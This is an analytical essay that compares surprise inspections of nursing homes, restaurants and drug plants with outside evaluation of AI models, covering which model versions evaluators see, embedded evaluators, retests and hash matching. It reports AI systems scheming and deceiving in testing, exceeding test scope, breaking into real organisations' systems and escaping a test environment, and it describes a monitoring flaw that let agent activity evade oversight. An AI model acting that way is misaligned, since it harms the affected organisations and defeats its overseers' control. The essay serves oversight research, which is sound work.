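The obvious remedy for a predictable interval is to vary it. Gandhi and colleagues simulated how many nursing-home residents' lives inspections would save each year, compared with having no inspections:

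| Number of inspections | Current timing | Fully unpredictable | Fixed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% fewer | 661 | 735 | 576 |
| Current number | 886 | 978 | 771 |
| 25% more | 1,112 | 1,225 | 973 |

Making the timing of inspections unpredictable, without changing their number, would save about 92 more lives a year. This estimate comes from a model rather than from a state that tried it, and it counts only the effort homes make before an inspection, not any repairs afterwards.

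Unpredictable timing also makes extra inspections slightly more valuable. Increasing inspections by 25% saves about 247 lives when timing is unpredictable and 226 under current timing, a difference of 9%. Gandhi and colleagues describe extra inspections as 50% more effective when timing is unpredictable, which is hard to reconcile with these totals.

The main drawback of random timing is that some homes would go a very long time between inspections. If every home had the same chance of a visit each week, and visits came every 53 weeks on average, about 29% of the gaps would exceed the legal limit of 15 months, and about one in seven would last more than two years. A legislature would have to abandon the limit to get the full benefit of random timing.

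States could vary the interval more within the current law. CMS officials told GAO that this might require more money, because states would have to carry out more surveys within nine months of the previous one. In principle, the total number of surveys need not rise, since one gap of three months and three of fifteen still average twelve. But three of those four surveys would take place right at the 15-month deadline, and any delay would break the law.

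CMS also gave states scheduling software meant to make surveys less predictable, but the state officials GAO spoke to didn't know it could do this.

Delays also make inspections irregular, but they reduce the number of inspections. McKnight's Long-Term Care News, a trade publication, put the national average gap between nursing-home surveys at 530 days, which means about 30% fewer inspections than Gandhi and colleagues assumed. In their simulations, a 25% cut in inspections loses 225 lives a year under current timing. Even if the remaining inspections became completely unpredictable, homes would still save about 150 fewer lives than they do now.

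### Nights and weekends

Inspectors who visit at an unusual hour can find problems that daytime inspectors miss. The Center for Medicare Advocacy describes a survey that began in the middle of a Sunday night. The team confirmed that staff were missing and, for the first time, cited the home for it.

That is only one home, but payroll data suggest that the hour of an inspection could matter a great deal. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* reports that homes add about 10 nurse hours on the peak day of an inspection, which is 26% of the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The weekend shortfall is therefore about 39 nurse hours, nearly four times the inspection increase, and a weekday inspector would miss it even after discounting all the extra staffing.

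Some of that drop may be harmless, for instance if homes schedule more routine treatment on weekdays. An inspector would have to check whether residents went without care.

Visits outside office hours also cost more because agencies may have to pay overtime, and the manager and records may be unavailable. In 2005, states already had trouble recruiting and keeping surveyors because hospitals competed for the same nurses. Regular night work could make the job less attractive. An agency could limit these problems by sending a small team on Sunday to count staff and talk to residents, then sending the other inspectors on Monday to examine the files.

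### Stopping the message

Several inspectors can keep neighbouring businesses from warning each other by starting at the same time, which Las Vegas has occasionally tried. This takes more staff time because every inspector has to travel. Suppose a mall has four restaurants, each inspection takes an hour, and the round trip takes another hour. One inspector can check all four in five hours, including travel, but four inspectors need eight hours in total, or 60% more. If they share a car, the agency saves fuel but still pays for all eight hours.

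Inspectors could have used those extra hours for other inspections. Simultaneous arrival therefore makes most sense where journeys are short or where a warning would let firms hide something dangerous.

After Upper Big Branch, federal mine inspectors began making special visits to troubled mines, sometimes at night or at weekends. On some of these visits they took control of the telephones to stop anyone warning the crews underground. Controlling the phones takes extra staff, since someone has to stay at the surface while colleagues travel to the coalface. The visits found many violations, but the agency had picked mines with poor records, so it is unclear from the totals how much controlling the phones contributed.

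For foreign inspections, FDA can book travel itself, use its own interpreter and tell as few people as possible. Local staff must then do work that the plant used to do, which is hard while so many of the agency's posts in India and China are vacant. No study has measured how much independent booking alone changes what inspectors find, because the India initiative cut notice at the same time.

### What leaks do to comparisons

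Leaks make the effect of surprise look smaller than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspector records 10 violations on a true surprise visit and 6 on an announced one. If firms foresee half of the visits that an agency calls unannounced, and prepare for them as well as for announced visits, those visits will record 8 violations on average. A study would then find a difference of 2 instead of 4. In general:

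**measured difference = true difference × (1 − share of unannounced visits that firms foresee).**

The formula can test whether leaks explain the small effect in supplier factories, where auditors found about 3% more violations on unannounced visits. If the true effect were 21%, as in Las Vegas restaurants, factories must have foreseen about six in seven of the unannounced audits. Even if the measured effect were 7%, the top of the confidence interval, they must have foreseen two-thirds. Leaks on that scale are possible, but tactics that need no warning, such as false time records, more likely explain much of why the difference is small.

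Most firms that can predict an inspection from the time since the last one know only roughly when inspectors will come, so they may prepare less than they would for an announced visit. Gandhi and colleagues found that nursing homes averaged nearly seven violations per inspection, with only about 0.1 more for each ten weeks that an inspection came earlier. But they could test this only for inspections 45 to 65 weeks after the last, when homes had mostly begun to prepare. Their model suggests that the usual build-up of effort before an inspection cuts the chance of a given violation by 19% on average. If so, inspectors who came midway between the usual inspection dates, before homes began to prepare, would find noticeably more violations.

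The Las Vegas comparison is less vulnerable to this problem, because every restaurant can count the months since its last inspection, whether the inspector visits it first or last. The 21% therefore measures only the effect of an extra hour or so of warning and excludes any tidying the restaurants had already done because an inspection was due.

Leaks are also unlikely to explain the small difference in the Danish hospital trial, since surveyors reached the unannounced hospitals about three months before those hospitals expected them. Leaks are a bigger concern for FDA's pilot in India and China, where plants in the unannounced group may hear of the visit from a hotel or a neighbouring plant. Before concluding from a small difference in the pilot that notice doesn't matter, FDA will need to know how many of those plants were surprised.

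## When outside evaluators test AI models, and which versions they are given

Outside evaluators can't test an unreleased AI model unannounced, the way FDA can inspect a drug plant. The model runs only on computers that its developer controls, so someone at the company has to turn on the evaluator's access, choose which version to share and decide when the access ends.

Outside evaluators who test an AI model before its release look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, or dangerous behaviour, such as evading its developer's control. They aim to find problems while the developer can still fix the model or hold it back. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, have published enough about their arrangements to show how this works at one company, though others may do it differently.

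Evaluators have more freedom once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported on several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It had downloaded the weights and run the models on its own servers, so it could choose when to test and could test what the public could use. But by then anyone else could download the weights too, and nobody can recall a model once others have copies.

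### How a snapshot differs from the released model

A developer trains a model over weeks or months and saves copies, called model snapshots, along the way. If outside evaluators start testing before training has finished, they test a snapshot that the public may never use.

In 2025, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing that snapshot. Anthropic released a later snapshot, in which it said the problem was largely gone. If Anthropic was right, Apollo's results made the released model look worse than it was, but tests of the early snapshot couldn't confirm Anthropic's claim. Testing earlier leaves more time to act on the results but gives a less accurate picture of what customers will get.

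The snapshot may also lack the released model's safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with a cyberattack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes leaving these off as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. Testing without them shows what the model could do if someone stole it or bypassed the filters, but not how well the filters work. Suppose a model completes 40% of attack tasks without safeguards, and the safeguards stop 90% of those successes, so that an ordinary customer would succeed at 4%. An evaluator who tested only one version couldn't work out the success rate of the other.

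A model's abilities also depend on its tools, such as web access or software for running programs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a simulated network to break into, with internet access deliberately on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber tests. This makes testing safer, but the results may be less informative about a model that customers can connect to the internet.

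The number of runs matters as well, because a short period of access can miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.**

AISI's 43 runs were more than enough to catch behaviour that occurred in about a fifth of them. But 43 runs would have about a 65% chance of missing behaviour that occurs in one run in 100. An evaluator would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it, yet a model with millions of users could behave this way many times a day.

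### Reading a report instead of testing a model

Some outside evaluations involve little new testing. Anthropic writes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviews the argument. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, along with other material. In February, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It also had its own estimate of how long a software task the model could complete, but had not made it for the review.

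In May 2026 METR published a review of a different part of Anthropic's case, the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

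METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Some of this evidence came from watching the released model, so nobody could have had it when Anthropic was deciding whether to release it. The absence of public reports is also weaker evidence than a test, particularly if a company that automated its research would keep quiet about it.

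### What METR could see in October 2026

Anthropic published the next risk report, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. In one part, the company argues that the risk from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that part for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

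The evaluators read the internal version of the report, which contains examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

But the reviewers had only the internal report. They describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and say they did not have the deeper access that Anthropic announced that month. A reviewer in this position can spot a bad argument or a missing test, but can't find a problem that the company overlooked.

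Preparing to share transcripts with an outside evaluator, METR, appears to have led Anthropic to correct a gap in its own search for security incidents. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had got into other organisations' real systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. The company discovered them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which had not yet examined them. They contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

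Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If limited capability is the main reason Anthropic was right, its conclusion could stop being true after the next big gain in capability.

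The risk report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2. METR published its review 97 days later, on 20 October. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5, which came too late to be included in the report. Nobody outside the company could have checked the conclusions about Model 2 by testing it, because Anthropic had kept it for internal use.

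Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but kept all their conclusions. An unused veto can still matter if reviewers tone down a draft to avoid it, though there is little sign of that in a review this critical.

### Evaluators inside the company

A developer can avoid the problem of a single test date by giving evaluators continuing access. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed this in September for all the leading companies (Amodei, 2026). Outside evaluators would have "ongoing, employee-like access" and would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. In principle, they could see the versions before and after the one a developer would have chosen to share.

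On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive such access. The team's six members have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's publications under the new terms. Anthropic can still require redactions.

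The first results appeared three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

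This is reasonable to protect, especially if the worry is that AI is advancing too fast. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't check, and METR says that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation. METR did keep the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that something important is missing.

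The deeper access led to a sharper verdict in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was published the same day and used the private report and extensive other data. The review agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. If they had, the public learned of it 113 days after the date the report covers, a delay that makes an early warning much less useful even if the risk at the time was small.

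*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argued before the access began that METR could not do the job because it was too small, had close social ties to people at AI companies, and would have no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed some of those ties, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies. Amodei had compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes sit alongside employees, but bank supervisors act for a government agency that the bank can't dismiss.

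The last objection is the most relevant to timing, because a developer that can end the access can also decide which months an outsider sees. The November reviews suggest that METR is willing to publish unwelcome findings, but they cover only the first few weeks of the arrangement, when ending it would have embarrassed Anthropic most.

### Four companies in one month

METR has also tried setting the assessment period first and then examining whatever models the companies had at the time. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write out before answering. The assessment period ran from 16 February to 16 March for all four companies.

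This suits the risk METR was studying, that AI agents working inside a company might act against its wishes. A model can pose that risk months before its release, or without ever being released. METR concluded that the agents of early 2026 could plausibly start small unauthorised operations but not make them hard to shut down, according to a summary by URIBurner (2026).

A shared evaluation window makes it harder for a company to wait until its best-behaved model is ready. But the companies took part voluntarily and knew about the exercise, and METR relied on each of them to identify its most capable model. A company could also finish training a stronger model soon after the window closed.

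The table sets out five of these evaluations. A dash marks a detail that does not appear to be public.

| Evaluation | Length of access | Who set the dates | Version examined | Released version retested? | Limits and changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, four developers, February–March 2026 | One-month window | — | Most capable internal models | — | No important redactions except where noted |
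| METR, Opus 4.6, May 2026 | — | — | A risk report, plus METR's own tests | Yes, some evidence came after release | The report's evidence was inadequate |
| UK AISI, Mythos 5, August 2026 | 43 runs, number of days — | — | Cyber safeguards off, internet on | — | Internet access is no longer standard |
| METR, misalignment, October 2026 | No model access for the review | Anthropic chose the report's coverage date | A report on the July models | No | Relied on one document |
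| METR, automated research, November 2026 | Three weeks from announcement to publication | — | Internal data and a report on the July models | — | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

The column on dates has the most gaps. FDA's inspection records had a similar gap until 2020. An evaluator could fill in the column by reporting the day the developer learned of the test and the day access began.

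### What rules and proposals require

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific than most such documents about which versions evaluators get. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers that sign the chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators assess such a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They also agree to give outside evaluators free access, once the model is released, to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. An evaluator with both can estimate what the model can do and how much of it the safeguards prevent.

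In the United States, the pressure so far has come from the White House rather than Congress. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body, the SI Force, has since given the leading developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Developers could meet that deadline without showing the auditor a particular model, so auditors' access will depend largely on their contracts.

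Congress has three main proposals before it, and none is law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations, with power to block dangerous models. They differ in when an outsider would look:

- The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors announced an outline on 19 November in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed by early December. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
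- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law.
- The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

When a model needs approval before release, the regulator has a strong reason to insist on testing the version that customers will get, because the decision depends on the test. The regulator also has to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. Developers might put off fixes if every small change needed approval, but if they could retrain an approved model every few weeks without asking again, the approved version would soon be out of use. Government evaluators inside a company could follow such changes as they happen, though someone would still have to decide which ones justify stopping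 a release.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

Periodic assessment has the same weakness as a fixed window. If evaluators came every six months and a company released a new version every two months, two in three versions would come out between visits. The draft also gives evaluators until 72 hours after their assessment ends to report an imminent risk. Read literally, this would let an evaluator who discovered the risk on the third day of a 30-day assessment wait another 30 days to report it. Critics objected more to the bill's proposed limits on the government's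 power to stop a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on 20 October that Anthropic would revise the bill.

The following month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation that go further, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Amodei also suggested that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

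That wait would help evaluators, who now have to work at the developer's pace. It might still leave little time for a full public assessment. METR's four-company exercise took 92 days from the start of its window to publication on 19 May, although METR could presumably have warned a company privately much sooner. A wait that starts when a model is finished helps only if outsiders have access from the first day, which the law or the contract would have to guarantee.

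## What the evidence on notice implies for AI evaluation

The argument for surprise inspections has five premises. The easiest to establish for AI developers is that they know in advance when they will be inspected, because evaluators need their permission to test an unreleased model. Developers can also refuse. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

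Developers can also change what an evaluator sees. Swapping one saved version of a model for another may take only minutes, less time than many of the quick fixes in restaurants. Retraining takes longer. METR (2024) noted that evaluators might worry about a developer adjusting a model to fail a test's specific tasks while keeping most of the abilities the test was meant to measure, though METR had not found a case of this.

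It is much less clear that such changes would be temporary. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) analyses a company that shows an auditor a fair model and then switches to a more accurate but possibly unfair one. The new model has to give the same answers to the auditor's original questions, so repeating them would not reveal the switch. But a developer has little reason to restore a model's tendency to deceive people. It has more reason to remove a safeguard that annoys customers or slows the model down, so temporary compliance seems most likely with safeguards of that kind.

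Nobody appears to have published direct evidence of a developer changing a model for a safety test and then changing it back. This is only weak reassurance, because few outsiders have had enough access to compare the two versions.

An evaluator's ability to detect staging depends heavily on access to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer that sometimes reported a model's response to a different input instead of the real one. They then trained neural networks to detect the false reports, varying the networks' size, number of queries and access to the model's inner workings. Access to the inner workings was decisive. In a separate test of whether models treated two groups equally, extra queries and computing power mattered more. The classifiers were tiny compared with commercial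 AI models, so the results may not carry over.

Evaluators have often had much less access than this. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers worked from seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

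The last premise, that surprise removes the problem without too much burden, fits AI worst. Even an evaluator who arrives without warning may have to test whichever version the developer provides.

### Choosing the date and choosing the version

Suppose an evaluator phones a developer in the morning and asks to test its new model that afternoon. The developer has no time to prepare, but it has twelve saved versions and knows from its own tests which one behaves best. If it shares that version and releases another, the evaluator's results will be accurate for a model that customers never use. A restaurant chain could do the same if it could send a surprise inspector to the cleanest of its twelve kitchens and display that grade in all of them.

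| | Developer picks the version | Evaluator picks the version |
|---|---|---|
| Developer knows the date | It can prepare for the test and share its best-behaved version | It can tidy documents and brief staff, but can't improve versions it has already saved without altering them |
| Date is a surprise | It can still share its best-behaved version | It has little chance to do either |

Evidence that developers do select versions comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Visitors ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers had tested several variants privately and could publish only the best result.

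The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025, when Meta was about to release its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images. The companies didn't need notice of an inspection to do this, because the public was voting all the time.

Singh and colleagues also submitted models of their own. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them in the ranking. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes in the ranking, so they had an interest in the result.

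Their simulation is less convincing. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another a gain of about 50 from testing 20. More variants should produce a larger gain, so the two figures can't both describe the same simulation.

LMArena, which runs the ranking, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulated gain depends on how much variation the researchers assumed. By LMArena's own analysis, 50 private tests add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, and that any developer may submit private variants if there is capacity.

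LMArena agreed to label a released model's score as provisional if the developer has tested more than ten models in parallel. The label will stay until the model has received 2,000 new votes.

LMArena is right about the margins of error, and new votes should correct a lucky score. But a safety evaluation usually ends when the report comes out, so nothing similar corrects its result. LMArena also said at first that it published only the score of the model a developer released. The blogger Simon Willison found this disappointing, because a developer could still test dozens of models and release the one with the highest score.

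The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, as saying that the published results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks, so the combined results could make Llama 4 look better than any single version was.

These cases concern tests of how good a model is, where a high score brings publicity and customers. They don't show that developers select versions for safety tests. Developers would have more reason to do so if a regulator's approval depended on the result, much as hospitals would have had more reason to prepare for the Danish trial if it had affected their accreditation.

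### The best of ten

A developer can get a misleadingly good result even when all its versions are equally good. Suppose it tests ten versions. Their scores will differ by chance, and if the errors follow a bell curve, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the versions' true score.

| Variants tested | Average luck of the best, in standard deviations | Points gained if one standard deviation is 10 points |
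|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

The margins of error for the identical copies imply a standard deviation of roughly ten points. If the standard deviation were about five points, 50 tests would produce LMArena's gain of 11. The two sides therefore disagree more about how noisy the scores are than about whether selection raises them.

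In a safety test, the developer would want a low score. Suppose ten variants each misbehave in 10% of runs, and the developer tests each one 100 times. The variant with the best result will on average misbehave in fewer than 6 of its 100 runs. The developer could report that figure without falsifying anything, and readers would think the model was a little over half as risky as it is.

Testing the chosen variant again removes the luck. In another 100 runs, it would misbehave about 10 times on average. An outside evaluator who runs new tests therefore avoids this error if the developer chose the variant using its own test results. The error returns if the developer can commission several outside evaluations and publish only the best result.

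If the variants really differ, the top scorer will keep part of its advantage on a retest. Suppose the true scores and the errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of ten variants will score about 22 points above the average variant, and about 11 of those points will remain on average when an evaluator tests it again. Customers benefit from this selection if the developer releases the variant it selected, but they are misled if it releases another one.

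Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result, including those of private variants, and limiting how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. Even publishing just the number of variants tested would help, because readers could then estimate how much of a high score might be luck.

Evaluators can face a similar problem when companies decide whether to appear in a report. Participants in METR's four-company pilot could leave without public mention at any point before they approved the use of their confidential information, so readers can't tell whether another company started and dropped out. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

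### A snapshot will keep, but a kitchen won't

An evaluator can retest last Friday's version of a model if someone has kept an unaltered copy, whereas an inspector can't return to last Friday's kitchen. The answers may vary from run to run, but the model is the same, so the date of a test on a stored version matters very little. A second evaluator can also repeat the first one's work on that version.

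Surprise still matters for anything a snapshot doesn't preserve, such as how staff respond to warnings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes a similar distinction, suggesting that unannounced reviews may add little where the evidence is hard for developers to manipulate in advance.

Evaluators also need more time to get started than an inspector who only needs a thermometer, because they may have to arrange computer access and learn how the company's systems work. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident but needed six. If they had arrived without warning, they might have spent much of the first day waiting for accounts.

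A model may also recognise a test that its developer did not expect, and behave differently because of it.

### Random versions and standing access

An evaluator could prevent the developer from choosing which version of a model is tested by drawing saved versions at random from the training log. Nobody appears to have proposed exactly this. The closest proposal is Apollo Research's, which would have outsiders examine intermediate versions, training data and the developer's response to warning signs. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo is concerned that a model may become more inclined to scheme during training and then stop showing it.

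Suppose a log lists 200 versions, 10 of which behave badly enough for a test to show it. An evaluator who draws 20 at random has about a 66% chance of picking at least one bad version. Drawing 50 raises this to about 95%. The developer can provide access to these versions through the same kind of interface it uses for released models. Evaluators can test them while training continues, so the tests need not delay a release.

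The log has to be complete, though. A developer could leave out an embarrassing version or supply a different file from the one the evaluator drew. Evaluators would also still have to test the final version separately, because they learn little about it from random draws.

Evaluators could have standing access instead of drawing versions at random. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators work inside companies continuously, with public reports at least quarterly. It compares this to US nuclear power, where the regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories call on all the leading companies to host evaluators, who should keep editorial control and receive no payment that depends on their findings.

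Some evidence already suggests that deeper access helps. In March 2026, a METR evaluator spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the systems that monitor its internal AI agents. Changing one setting caused the system to mislabel an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely. METR said the flaw would have been "highly non-obvious" to someone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. The discovery came from being able to examine the system closely, not from surprise.

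Continuous access may lead staff to avoid frank discussions in front of evaluators or move them elsewhere, and evaluators who spend years in the same office may lose some independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests having the evaluators' colleagues outside the company review their findings.

Calling evaluators "embedded" also doesn't guarantee them much access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive had pledged in September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

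### Retesting the released model

The simplest way to check whether a developer has released the version it shared with evaluators is to test the released version. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes unannounced spot checks inside companies, partly to see whether earlier conclusions still hold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous automated monitoring of released systems' behavior, because an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

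An outsider can do some of this today by opening an ordinary customer account. The developer doesn't have to approve the test or know about it, although it might recognise the evaluator from the questions or the volume of use. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations. Three of them involved no company, and all three covered Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families.

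A retest should use new questions as well as the old ones, since a developer that has seen the old questions could prepare a model for them. Singh and colleagues found that training on questions from Chatbot Arena raised a model's win rate on a similar automated test from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that the automated test is not the Arena, but the result still shows how much a model can gain from practising on similar questions.

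Retests need many runs to detect changes in rare behaviour. If the tested version misbehaves in 1% of runs and the released one in 2%, an evaluator would need about 2,300 runs of each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Evaluators can automate much of this work, so they can repeat a test far more often than a health department could inspect a restaurant.

The main limitation of retests is that they only work on public models, so they miss models that a company uses only internally. By the time a model is public, it may already have caused harm. Testers using a customer account also usually can't see what the model would do without its safeguards.

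### Matching digital fingerprints

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one number in a model's weights will almost certainly change the hash. If an evaluator records the hash of the version it tested, someone can later check whether the released version has the same one.

Finding someone trustworthy to do the checking is difficult. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests giving this job to the company whose computers run the model, but that doesn't work if the developer runs the model on its own computers. An evaluator could instead compare the probabilities that the two models assign to possible words. This is a weaker check, because developers may add noise or a watermark to stop others from copying their models.

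*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposed running the test inside a protected part of a computer, which would produce fingerprints of the model and its code. Users could then verify that they were talking to the audited model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposed comparing fingerprints from training, testing and release, and estimated that this was one to four years away. It was unclear whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

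Matching fingerprints prove only that the released model's files are the same as those of the model that was tested. They would still match if a developer tested ten variants and released the one that scored best by luck. Every routine fix to the model changes its fingerprint, so a mismatch can be innocent. As *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) explains, a mismatch would tell users that nobody had evaluated the system, but not whether the change had made it more dangerous.

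### Security and cost

Developers object that outsiders could leak trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that this worry had led Anthropic and OpenAI to seek considerable control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic also says that some safety information could help malicious actors.

Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks. METR says in *How we protect confidential information* (2026) that only researchers working on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's outputs, and that everyone at METR refers to the model by an animal codename. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that working at the developer's offices can be safer than sending sensitive material over the internet. It suggests company laptops, limits on what evaluators can take away and a waiting period before they can join a competitor.

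These precautions address the security objection better than restricting access to the model does. If Goyal and colleagues' findings hold for larger models, extra queries can make up for limited access in some audits, but not in detecting manipulated evidence. A developer that hides a model's inner workings to protect its secrets would then also make staging harder to detect.

Unannounced evaluations place an extra burden on developers, who may have to find staff at short notice or pause a large training run, and may be less willing to take part voluntarily. Vetting evaluators and preparing their laptops in advance would remove some of the delay while keeping the date secret. Standing access avoids repeated set-up but occupies evaluators full-time, and few organisations are qualified to do the work.

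Security failures are expensive too. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". An evaluation that prevented one such incident might pay for itself, but nobody can say how often evaluations would prevent one.

A harder objection is that voluntary evaluation puts cooperative developers at a disadvantage, because their faults may be published while developers that refuse evaluation keep theirs private. Rules that applied to every leading developer would largely remove that disadvantage, but they would have to specify who chooses the model version to be tested and when the evaluation takes place.
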